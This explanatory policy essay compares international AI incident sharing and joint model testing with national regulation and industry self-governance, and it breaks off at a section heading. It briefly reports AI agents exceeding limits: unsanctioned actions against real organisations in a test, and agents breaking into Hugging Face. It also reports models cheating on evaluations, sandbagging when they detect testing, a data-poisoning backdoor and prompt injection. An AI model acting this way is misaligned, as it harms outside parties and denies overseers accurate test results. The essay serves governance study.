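# International sharing of AI risk information and joint testing of AI models, compared with national regulation and industry self-governance

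## What is shared, what is tested, and who does it today

In international sharing of AI risk information, governments, companies and researchers in different countries warn each other about dangerous AI systems. In joint testing, government institutes from several countries work together to design or run tests of the same AI model and compare their findings. Both practices centre on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but people use them almost everywhere. A flaw can therefore do harm in a country that had no part in building the model and has no right to inspect it.

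Governments began this work recently. The British and American AI institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. That November they published a joint pre-release test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, had caused incidents serious enough to make this work urgent. The current dispute is over who should collect warnings about AI risks and who should run the tests.

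### Five kinds of risk information

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or breaks a safety boundary. In 2026, for example, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Whoever runs the system usually learns of an incident first. In this case that was UK AISI, but more often it is the developer or a business that has built the model into its own service.

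A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. Suppose an AI agent with access to a company's files tries to send a list of passwords to an outside address, and a filter blocks the message. The company that runs the filter knows about the attempt, but nobody else may ever find out, because there is no victim to complain.

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit. An AI office assistant is vulnerable to "prompt injection" if it summarises a web page containing hidden instructions and follows those instead of the user's. The first to find a flaw may be an outside researcher, the developer's security staff or an attacker. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that such flaws often fit badly into the procedures for disclosing ordinary software bugs.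 Some attacks work on more than one model, so a researcher who warns a single company may leave others exposed. The essay also cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could plant a hidden weakness in models of very different sizes. Anyone who trains a model on public text containing those documents could end up with the same weakness.

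A threat report describes an attacker and their method. For example, a company might notice a group using stolen passwords to reach an unreleased model, and share the group's IP addresses with other developers. Company security teams tend to see such activity first, though sometimes intelligence agencies do.

A finding about a dangerous capability concerns what a model could do, whether or not anyone has misused it. For example, in spring 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Developers' internal testers usually make such findings first, followed by outside testers if the developer gives them pre-deployment access (permission to test a model before its release).

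The law treats a warning differently depending on whether it is shared information or an incident report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, explained the difference in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency. Information sharing is continuous and goes in many directions among companies, researchers and governments. An incident report is a formal notice that normally goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a set time after the event. Developers share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" through the Forum, which takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

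Near misses fit neither channel well, because no harm has occurred to trigger a notice and the event may not expose a specific flaw that a company could pass on. The slides also caution against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties, and against deadlines too short for proper analysis. The Forum's members would carry those duties, so they have an interest in keeping them light. Still, a company has a clear reason not to share information if it fears that doing so will count as a legal notification.

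### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union jointly set out much of the procedure in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide covers automated capability tests, in which software grades the answers. It leaves problems specific to testing agents to other documents, though many of its steps also apply to agents.

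A tester might want to know whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network. The tester first writes down the exact ability to test, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a server without human help, and then picks tasks that require it. One common task is the "capture the flag" puzzle, where the model must retrieve a hidden string of text from a deliberately weak machine. If the tasks are so easy that every strong model scores near the top, the results don't distinguish those models from one another. The answers to tasks that have been on the internet for years may also be in the model's training data. Keeping questions or answers private reduces that risk.

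Next, the tester gives the model tools, because a model on its own only produces text. For a hacking task, these are a command line, a way to run code, and a program that feeds the results of each action back to the model. All of this runs inside a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the outside world. The choice of tools matters because the public uses an AI system, which is a model together with its tools, filters and interface. Members of the Network agree that evaluators should test systems as well as bare models, but AISI wrote after their December 2025 meeting that how to do so was an open question.

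The tester then tries to draw out the model's full ability, a stage called elicitation. This can mean rewording the instructions, reducing the model's refusals or correcting its misunderstandings of the task. Too little elicitation leaves some of the model's abilities undetected, while too much tuning to the test questions produces a score the model would not reach elsewhere. In its guide, the Network asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

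One attempt per task is rarely enough, because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains the usual statistic, pass@k, which is the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in *k* separate runs. The choice of *k* has a large effect on the result. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − 0.8^*k*, which is 20% for one run and about 89% for ten.

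Grading is simple when the answer is a hidden string. For open-ended answers, evaluators write a scoring guide and often have a second language model apply it. Under the Network's guide, evaluators should check those grades against human judgement on a representative sample. A pass rate shows how often the model succeeded, but not how it succeeded or whether a software bug spoiled the run. UK AISI therefore also analyses the transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what the model did. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

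### Why competent testers get different results

Two teams can follow all of these steps and still publish different scores, often because they let the model use different amounts of computing. UK AISI expresses hacking ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and about four hours with 50 million. For the most advanced models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly two hours to 14.

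A cap on tokens cuts off the longest tasks first, since those need the most tokens. No model that UK AISI tested finished a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. The effect varies by subject. On a health benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. Testers had good reasons to set low caps, which keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI notes that, until recently, a larger budget rarely changed the outcome because many models got stuck early.

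The 40-minute and four-hour figures are both valid. The lower one describes what a low-budget attempt yields, and the higher one is closer to what a patient, well-funded attacker could get. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, even the higher figure is a lower bound. A minister who sees either figure without the test's budget could easily misjudge the model.

Results can also differ because institutes word their instructions to a model differently. Under the Network's guide, evaluators comparing models should always score answers in the same way, but they may adapt their instructions to each model when they want to find its best performance, so two institutes can make different and defensible choices. One team may also have a version of the model without its safeguards while the other has the public product.

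A newer difficulty is that some models can tell when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes this as a current practical problem for safety testing. It calls for evaluations that still work when a model might understate its abilities, which is known as sandbagging. If one team's test looks more artificial than another's, the two teams could get different results for that reason alone.

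### Levels of access

How much a tester can find out also depends on how much access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about the model, and time, and combines them into levels AL1 to AL3. Ordinary public use falls below all of these levels. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, matches the levels to particular kinds of data and records.

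| Access | What the tester can do | What the developer discloses | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Query the released product, with its filters and usage limits in place | Published documents | Checks after release only |
| AL1, "black-box" | Query the model before release and read its outputs | Basic documentation | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | See some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word; train the model further on chosen examples | Training methods, safety measures, results of internal tests | Large jumps in capability |
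| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training | Training data, design reasons, full internal findings, security design | Step changes in capability, or cases where release depends on the result |

When a model refuses a request, a member of the public cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or a filter is hiding it. A tester with early access can ask for a version that does not refuse to find out which. Internal records show which tests the developer ran, on which version of the model, and which tests it left out, none of which a tester can learn by querying the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes a tester less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but concede that it also raises the risk of leaks.

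Time is often the tightest limit. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and the private evaluation group Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the longest periods in their scheme exceed 20 working days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose a match between the code's standards and their three levels, but this is their own interpretation.

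Private groups do much of this testing, but government institutes bring knowledge that a private group may lack. AISI made this argument in 2024, saying that state-backed testers can draw on national security expertise.

### Who does the work

Proposals for organising information sharing and model testing take four forms, which differ in who receives the information and who can require it. An international institution would be a new body, created by treaty or a similar agreement, with its own staff and a permanent role in collecting reports or testing models. In a network of willing governments, each institute keeps its own powers and cooperates where it chooses. Under national or regional law, a legislature requires developers to test models or report incidents, and a regulator enforces the requirement. Under industry self-governance, companies set the terms through voluntary commitments,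 contracts with outside testers and shared channels such as the Frontier Model Forum's. Real arrangements mix these forms. For example, UK AISI is a state body, but Anthropic and OpenAI work with it voluntarily.

The main bodies are these:

- UK AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with the task of informing governments about the risks of advanced AI.
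- CAISI is the US government's AI testing and standards centre, part of NIST in the Commerce Department.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. For models that pose "systemic risk", those rules require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, among other duties.
- The Network is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It joins Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Its members dropped the older name, International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in December 2025, when the UK government took over as coordinator.
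- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, develops shared definitions and policy guidance on AI.
- The G7 is a political forum of seven large advanced economies. Its leaders discussed incident sharing at their June 2026 summit, to which France also invited AI executives, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.
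- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess evidence. Its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in its first report.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for all 193 member states. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027.
- The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own body for exchanging information about threats and flaws.

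China is building a separate structure, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now called CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the current name follows President Trump's decision to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government language. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) describe the same change at the State Department in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. Much of the centre's published work still uses the abbreviation CAISI.

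The centre tests models under voluntary agreements, which it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It focuses on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and has run joint tests with UK AISI. But its mandate also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

A month later an executive order set up a different voluntary scheme, under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The Treasury and two security agencies lead it, and NIST has only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the scheme would connect to CAISI's testing or run separately. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by the news site The Information,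 relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

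## The case for an international institution

Supporters of an international institution argue that national governments may be unable to investigate the AI systems that affect their citizens. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) report in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, citing the International Telecommunication Union, that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. Suppose an AI agent on an American company's servers wipes patient records at a hospital in Ghana. The logs that would explain the failure are held by a company that Ghana does not regulate. The US government might obtain them, but it would probably learn nothing of a similar failure at a Chinese developer, and the Chinese government has the same problem with American developers.

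The argument gained some force in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach in its first thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that a local failure could spread across national boundaries, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security". The breach shows that an agent can get from one organisation into another, but both companies are American, so harm to a second country is an extrapolation.

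The other argument for an international institution is that it would give more countries a say. Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, count 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance. They concede that the OECD and the G7 can agree on technical standards faster than the UN. But in their view the UN offers "legitimacy through inclusion and universality", whereas they argue that rules written by a small group of countries would reflect the interests of the few states and companies that build AI. Norway paid for their paper, and its prime minister later became a leading advocate of a new institution. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior public figures, have also called for a more inclusive global dialogue.

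Risks that cross borders are a reason to cooperate, but not necessarily to found an institution. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government and backed by nine governments and nine companies, also starts from the premise that the risks cross borders, but it lists international organisations among the actors that cannot manage them alone. The case for a new body therefore rests mostly on the countries that belong to no club of cooperating states, and on the value of a permanent staff whose job is to act on warnings.

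### The Call for Control

In September 2026, national leaders backed the idea. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched a joint appeal and recruited others. Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. Stubb published the appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September.

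The leaders made three demands, each addressed to someone different:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
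- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Call's wording is looser than the headlines suggested. The leaders demand mandatory testing from companies but don't say who would make it mandatory. They commit themselves only to exploring an institution. They ask governments for shared incident reporting but don't list it among the institution's functions. A state could sign the Call in good faith and still want national agencies to share warnings with each other, without a central collector.

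The first list of signatories had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and the statement remained open to others. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed by then.

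Those absences matter because roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's first report. All other countries together have about a tenth. However, the first list included five of the ten members of the Network of AI institutes (Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission), so the signatories are not short of testing experience.

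Norway took a modest next step on 12 November, when its digitalisation minister and the British AI minister signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They agreed that UK AISI and its Norwegian counterpart would share testing practices, and that they would look for ways their countries' initiatives could reinforce cooperation in multilateral forums. The statement has no legal force and does not mention a new institution.

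### What Bengio asked of the Security Council

Two days after the Call, the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI and international security. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Council that AI had created a threat that none of its members "can contain alone", and that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

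Bengio wanted developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to release. Governments would license frontier AI, as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and would require liability insurance. Companies would have to monitor and report all security incidents, using a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Bengio also called for technical work on AI that is safe by design, with international agreements to guarantee it.

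The words "safe to train" depart furthest from the Call, whose signatories asked for tests before deployment. A duty that begins when a company prepares to release a model does little about harm the model causes during the company's own testing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still under evaluation at the time. A licence to train could address such harm, but it would also intrude far more on a company's business, because officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist.

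Bengio described duties and agreements but did not name an institution to run them. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the same meeting that they also favoured common testing standards and some form of incident notification, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The American government rejected international controls, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

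### How the institution's functions might work

The Call does not describe how an institution would carry out its three functions. But existing bodies do comparable work, and their procedures suggest what each function would require.

A testing standard would have to specify the tasks, the computing budget, the version of the model and the tester's level of access, because differences in these choices now lead competent institutes to different results. Experts from the AI institutes could draft the standard, and a council of member states could adopt it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, works in roughly this way. Its council adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty each time, and a state whose own rules differ must notify the organisation. Governments would still need to write an AI standard into national law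 before it bound any company. Camelli and de Mooij propose a similar Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, with common tests, shared risk categories and agreed thresholds for disclosure. They want regulators to develop it with the UN panel, but the panel may not be able to take on that role because its mandate excludes prescribing policy.

Verification means checking that a state or company is doing what it agreed to do. Suppose members agree that outsiders must test every frontier model for hacking ability before its release. The verifier needs a list of the models in scope, which developers or national regulators would declare. It must then confirm that the testers examined the same model that the company released, perhaps by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights, and repeat a sample of the tests. Finding undeclared models is much harder, because inspectors would have to look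 for indirect signs, such as large purchases of specialised chips or a data centre drawing more electricity than its stated work requires. The Call uses the phrase "enable verification", which could mean that the institution does this work itself or only supplies methods and training to national agencies.

Convening depends on the other two functions, though it sounds like the simplest of the three. Suppose the threshold is breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. An AI institute sees a model do this and notifies the secretariat. Technical staff check the transcript and the budget, and the chair convenes the members within a fixed number of days. The members might warn hospitals and power companies, ask the developer to delay the release, or decide that no action is needed. The right to convene doesn't include the right to decide, and the leaders proposed no voting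 rule or deadline. The meeting is also much less useful if the developer made the discovery months earlier and told nobody.

### Four designs

Researchers had outlined such bodies well before the Call. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, describes a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint project for safety research. The commission resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the research project resembles CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The standard-setting organisation could look like ICAO or, with stronger powers, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The table gives the powers, membership and funding of the existing bodies, and what a similar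 AI body would do with a warning.

| Design | Powers | Membership | Funding | What it would do with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel (IPCC) | Reviews published evidence; cannot demand data | 195 governments | Voluntary contributions; authors work unpaid | Assess it in a public report |
| Auditor of regulators (ICAO) | Sets standards, audits national authorities and publishes serious failings | 193 states | Dues from members | Press the national regulator to act, and alert other states if it does not |
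| Inspectorate (IAEA) | Inspects sites under agreements with states; can refer violations to the Security Council | About 180 states | Dues from members, plus voluntary contributions | Send inspectors and report to its governing board |
| Shared laboratory (CERN) | Runs its own research; has no power over outsiders | About 25 states, nearly all European | Contributions scaled to national income | Reproduce the problem and publish a remedy |

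An IPCC for AI would be the easiest institution to set up, but also the weakest. The IPCC's authority comes partly from having governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. But a full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, so a warning about a particular model would be out of date long before it was published. Ho and colleagues also noted that scientific consensus is hard to reach in a field that changes so fast.

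*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, gives the most detailed treatment of the ICAO model. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave companies to their national regulators. Auditors would examine whether a country's rules, and its enforcement of them, meet the international standard. Member states could then refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and refuse to sell it specialised chips. In the Ghanaian example, the organisation would check whether the American regulator had supervised the company properly, and would not need to hold the company's model or logs. This would appeal to states that guard their secrets, but it requires a regulator to audit. The American executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Tanner and colleagues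 note, so auditors would find little to certify at the federal level.

An international inspectorate would visit developers and data centres itself, which suits a world in which governments do not trust each other's regulators. The comparison with nuclear inspection is imperfect, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and seal the container, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them onto a portable drive. Newer proposals therefore focus on hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the computing used in a training run and verifying the limits by tracking chips and checking their use. The plan requires the United States and China to lead it.

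A shared laboratory is a different kind of institution because it produces knowledge and has no authority over anyone. Its staff could investigate flaws that affect many companies' models, work that a single company has little reason to do for its rivals. Ho and colleagues warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the developers, where their work could have more effect, and that it would depend on the developers for access to the best models. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, but an AI laboratory could not follow that rule if it found a working method of attack.

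Zeff and colleagues report that Carney has suggested another possibility, a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and which coordinates national financial regulators without treaty powers. If that is the model, the body would be more like a network than an inspectorate.

### What the UN's existing bodies may do

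The UN already has a limited version of the scientific panel. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members, who serve in a personal capacity. They write annual reports and shorter thematic briefs on AI outside the military domain. Their work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and their findings do not need UN approval. They cannot inspect a company, demand its records or order a test. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's remit is three years.

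Camelli and de Mooij describe the panel's companion, the Global Dialogue, as a forum that meets for two days a year and does not negotiate, so it cannot draft a treaty. The UN gave it no new regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff. It has no mandate to meet again after its second session. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which some participants saw the first session as a real opening for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found its discussions abstract.

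The consultations before that session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and public institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking makes sense for a country with no AI computing hub, but it complicates the case for an institution devoted to frontier risk. A body open to every state would probably have to offer its poorer members something besides warnings about models they did not build. The Call seems to account for this, since it advocates trusted evaluation in every region and oversight that does not widen the gap in access to AI.

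Neither UN body can carry out the functions named in the Call. The panel could advise on where to set a threshold and the Dialogue could discuss it, but someone else would have to adopt it, measure models against it and convene the members. The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, whose 2024 report led to both bodies, considered an international AI agency and did not recommend one, but left the option open in case the risks grew more serious.

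### Would it be slow, political or unable to set a threshold?

The UN's record supports the complaint about speed. Member states promised the panel in September 2024, created it eleven months later and received its first report in July 2026, about 21 months after the promise. According to that report, the software tasks that AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months. At that rate, they would have doubled three to five times in those 21 months. The panel has no powers over anyone, and stronger powers have taken far longer to establish. States signed ICAO's founding treaty in 1944, but its compulsory safety audits of national authorities did not begin until 1999.

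Defenders can reply that an international institution is slow to set up but can act faster once it exists. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach about two months after the event, and an ICAO-style council can amend a technical standard without ratification by every parliament. But the panel could publish quickly because no government had to approve the text, and governments would be unlikely to give up their right of approval over a body that could hold back a commercial product. A more practical answer is to start with the institutes and reporting channels that already exist and add legal powers later, which fits the Call's wording about building on existing mechanisms.

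The charge of politicisation is most serious for a body that has power to lose. The UN panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise its evidence. An inspectorate could not avoid politicisation by withholding recommendations, because accusing a state is political whatever the evidence. Iran's secret nuclear facilities became public in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not refer the country to the Security Council until February 2006. An AI inspectorate that relied on the Council would face a further obstacle because the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, can each veto Council resolutions.

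Trager and colleagues' design avoids the veto by leaving enforcement to each member's trade policy. This works in aviation, where the American regulator assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards and bars the airlines of those that fail from adding flights to the United States. But that sanction works because foreign airlines want American passengers. In AI, the importing countries mostly depend on the supplier, and a country that refused goods and services made with American models would do considerable damage to its own economy. Trade restrictions would therefore put strong pressure on a small state that had become a haven for careless developers, but not on either of the states that matter most.

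Some governments may want protection in case an international institution is captured. *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, November 2026), from the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers, recommends international cooperation and incident reporting. It also recommends that Europe expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of companies and non-European actors. National capacity of that kind would let a state check an international body's findings, though it would duplicate some work.

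Setting thresholds may be the hardest problem. The IAEA can use a threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a state to make one bomb, and competent inspectors will agree on the weight. There is no such scale for AI capabilities. Suppose the members agreed to meet whenever a model could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. On UK AISI's figures, the most advanced models would fall below that threshold with a small computing budget and above it with a large one. A developer that wanted to avoid a meeting could test with the small budget, and a model that hid its ability could keep the score down without anyone intending it.

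The institution could write the budget into the standard, or use the amount of computing in the training run as a rough first filter. Computing is easier to measure than ability, though a more efficient model can reach the same ability with less of it. The precision needed also depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. If the only consequence is a meeting, a false alarm takes up a few days of officials' time, and the members can accept a low and rather crude threshold with room for judgement. If crossing it stops a company from releasing a product, the company will contest every detail of the test, and a crude threshold will not withstand the challenge. The Call asks only for the power to convene, so this objection is easier to answer for its proposal than for Bengio's licensing scheme, which would need a threshold that holds up in court.

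## The case for a network of willing governments

Governments that already trust each other can start testing models and sharing warnings without a treaty, voting rule or common threshold, if each country's institute keeps its own powers and chooses its partners. The UK and the United States, for example, published their first joint test of a model seven months after agreeing to work together. Supporters of this approach would begin with the few countries that employ people able to evaluate frontier models, and let the methods spread to others.

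Some testing methods are already spreading between governments. In June 2026 UK AISI released its Engineering Playbook, an open guide to the software behind its tests, written partly for organisations that want to build their own institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and that ten other countries have bodies like AISI, many of which had British help. But software is easier to copy than the other things a new institute needs, such as staff who can tell a weak model from a badly run test and developers who will give it access to their models.

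### How the Network is organised

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed its founding document, the Seoul Statement, and were potential members. But in September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. Technical experts from the ten members first met in San Francisco that November.

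The network is lightly organised. One member, currently the UK, coordinates the work, and the institutes meet alongside research conferences and AI summits. They also divide up the writing. Around the time of their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada's about what evaluators should publish, and France's about priorities when money and time are short. The French advice, summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is useful for a small institute. It recommends first working out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then running cheap tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

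The members dropped "safety" from the Network's name at their December 2025 meeting in San Diego (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*). The British and American institutes had both removed the word from their own names earlier that year. The UK government presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

The Network's purpose has narrowed to working out how to measure a model, and each government decides for itself whether the result is alarming. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* treats the old remit as the narrower one. That may be right about the subject matter, since members can now measure any ability of a model, harmful or not.

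The members' discussions reflect this division of labour. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state their aim before they start, report each test separately and consider how a model performs in different languages. The members had not agreed on whether a test needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Without one, two institutes can agree that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks and still disagree about whether that result is cause for concern.

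The Network cannot order a developer to hand over a model, make a member test one, or require anyone to report an incident. So far it has mainly produced agreed methods. Its first best-practice guide came out 20 months after the San Francisco meeting, about as long as the UN took between promising a scientific panel and receiving its first report. The institutes had published a joint testing exercise on AI agents a year before the guide, and they plan to write further guidance with particular attention to agents.

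### The Paris Declaration

The institutes' political leaders have made broader promises. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Declaration. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Governments and companies signed the same text, which contains three commitments.

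The first is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover loss of control and misuse, especially for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The signatories do not seem to want a rival to the existing Network, since they gave it a role in making results comparable. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository.

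The repository might hold testing tools, risk assessments, stress-test results, and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Suppose the French institute finds that a model's safeguards fail in long conversations. Kenya's institute could take the protocol from the repository, run the test in Swahili and compare its results with the French ones. But the signatories did not say who would run the repository or who would decide what counts as non-sensitive, so a cautious contributor could withhold the findings that other governments most need.

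In the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much discretion. Their firmest promise is to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use. A working shutdown mechanism might have limited the Hugging Face breach, which began during OpenAI's own testing.

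Governments promised less under this heading. They recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country, but did not promise to pass such a law.

The third commitment covers information sharing, reporting and early warning. The signatories call rapid-alert systems "essential", but the text published by the Dutch government is weaker on what anyone will do. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures of control. They have not yet decided that they need a new alert system, but they see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

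The wording does have two strengths. It includes "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover near misses, and it applies to warnings between companies, between governments, and between companies and governments. Governments also committed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, who may be the only source of a warning if a company stays silent.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Dutch version, dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI and the civil-society groups. The nine remaining companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft,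 Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Five of the nine governments that signed the Declaration are outside the Network. The signatories include France, Japan and the UK, none of which was among the first to sign the Call for Control. Such governments may find it easier to sign a text that builds on existing bodies than one that points towards a new institution. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

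### The Manchester Compact

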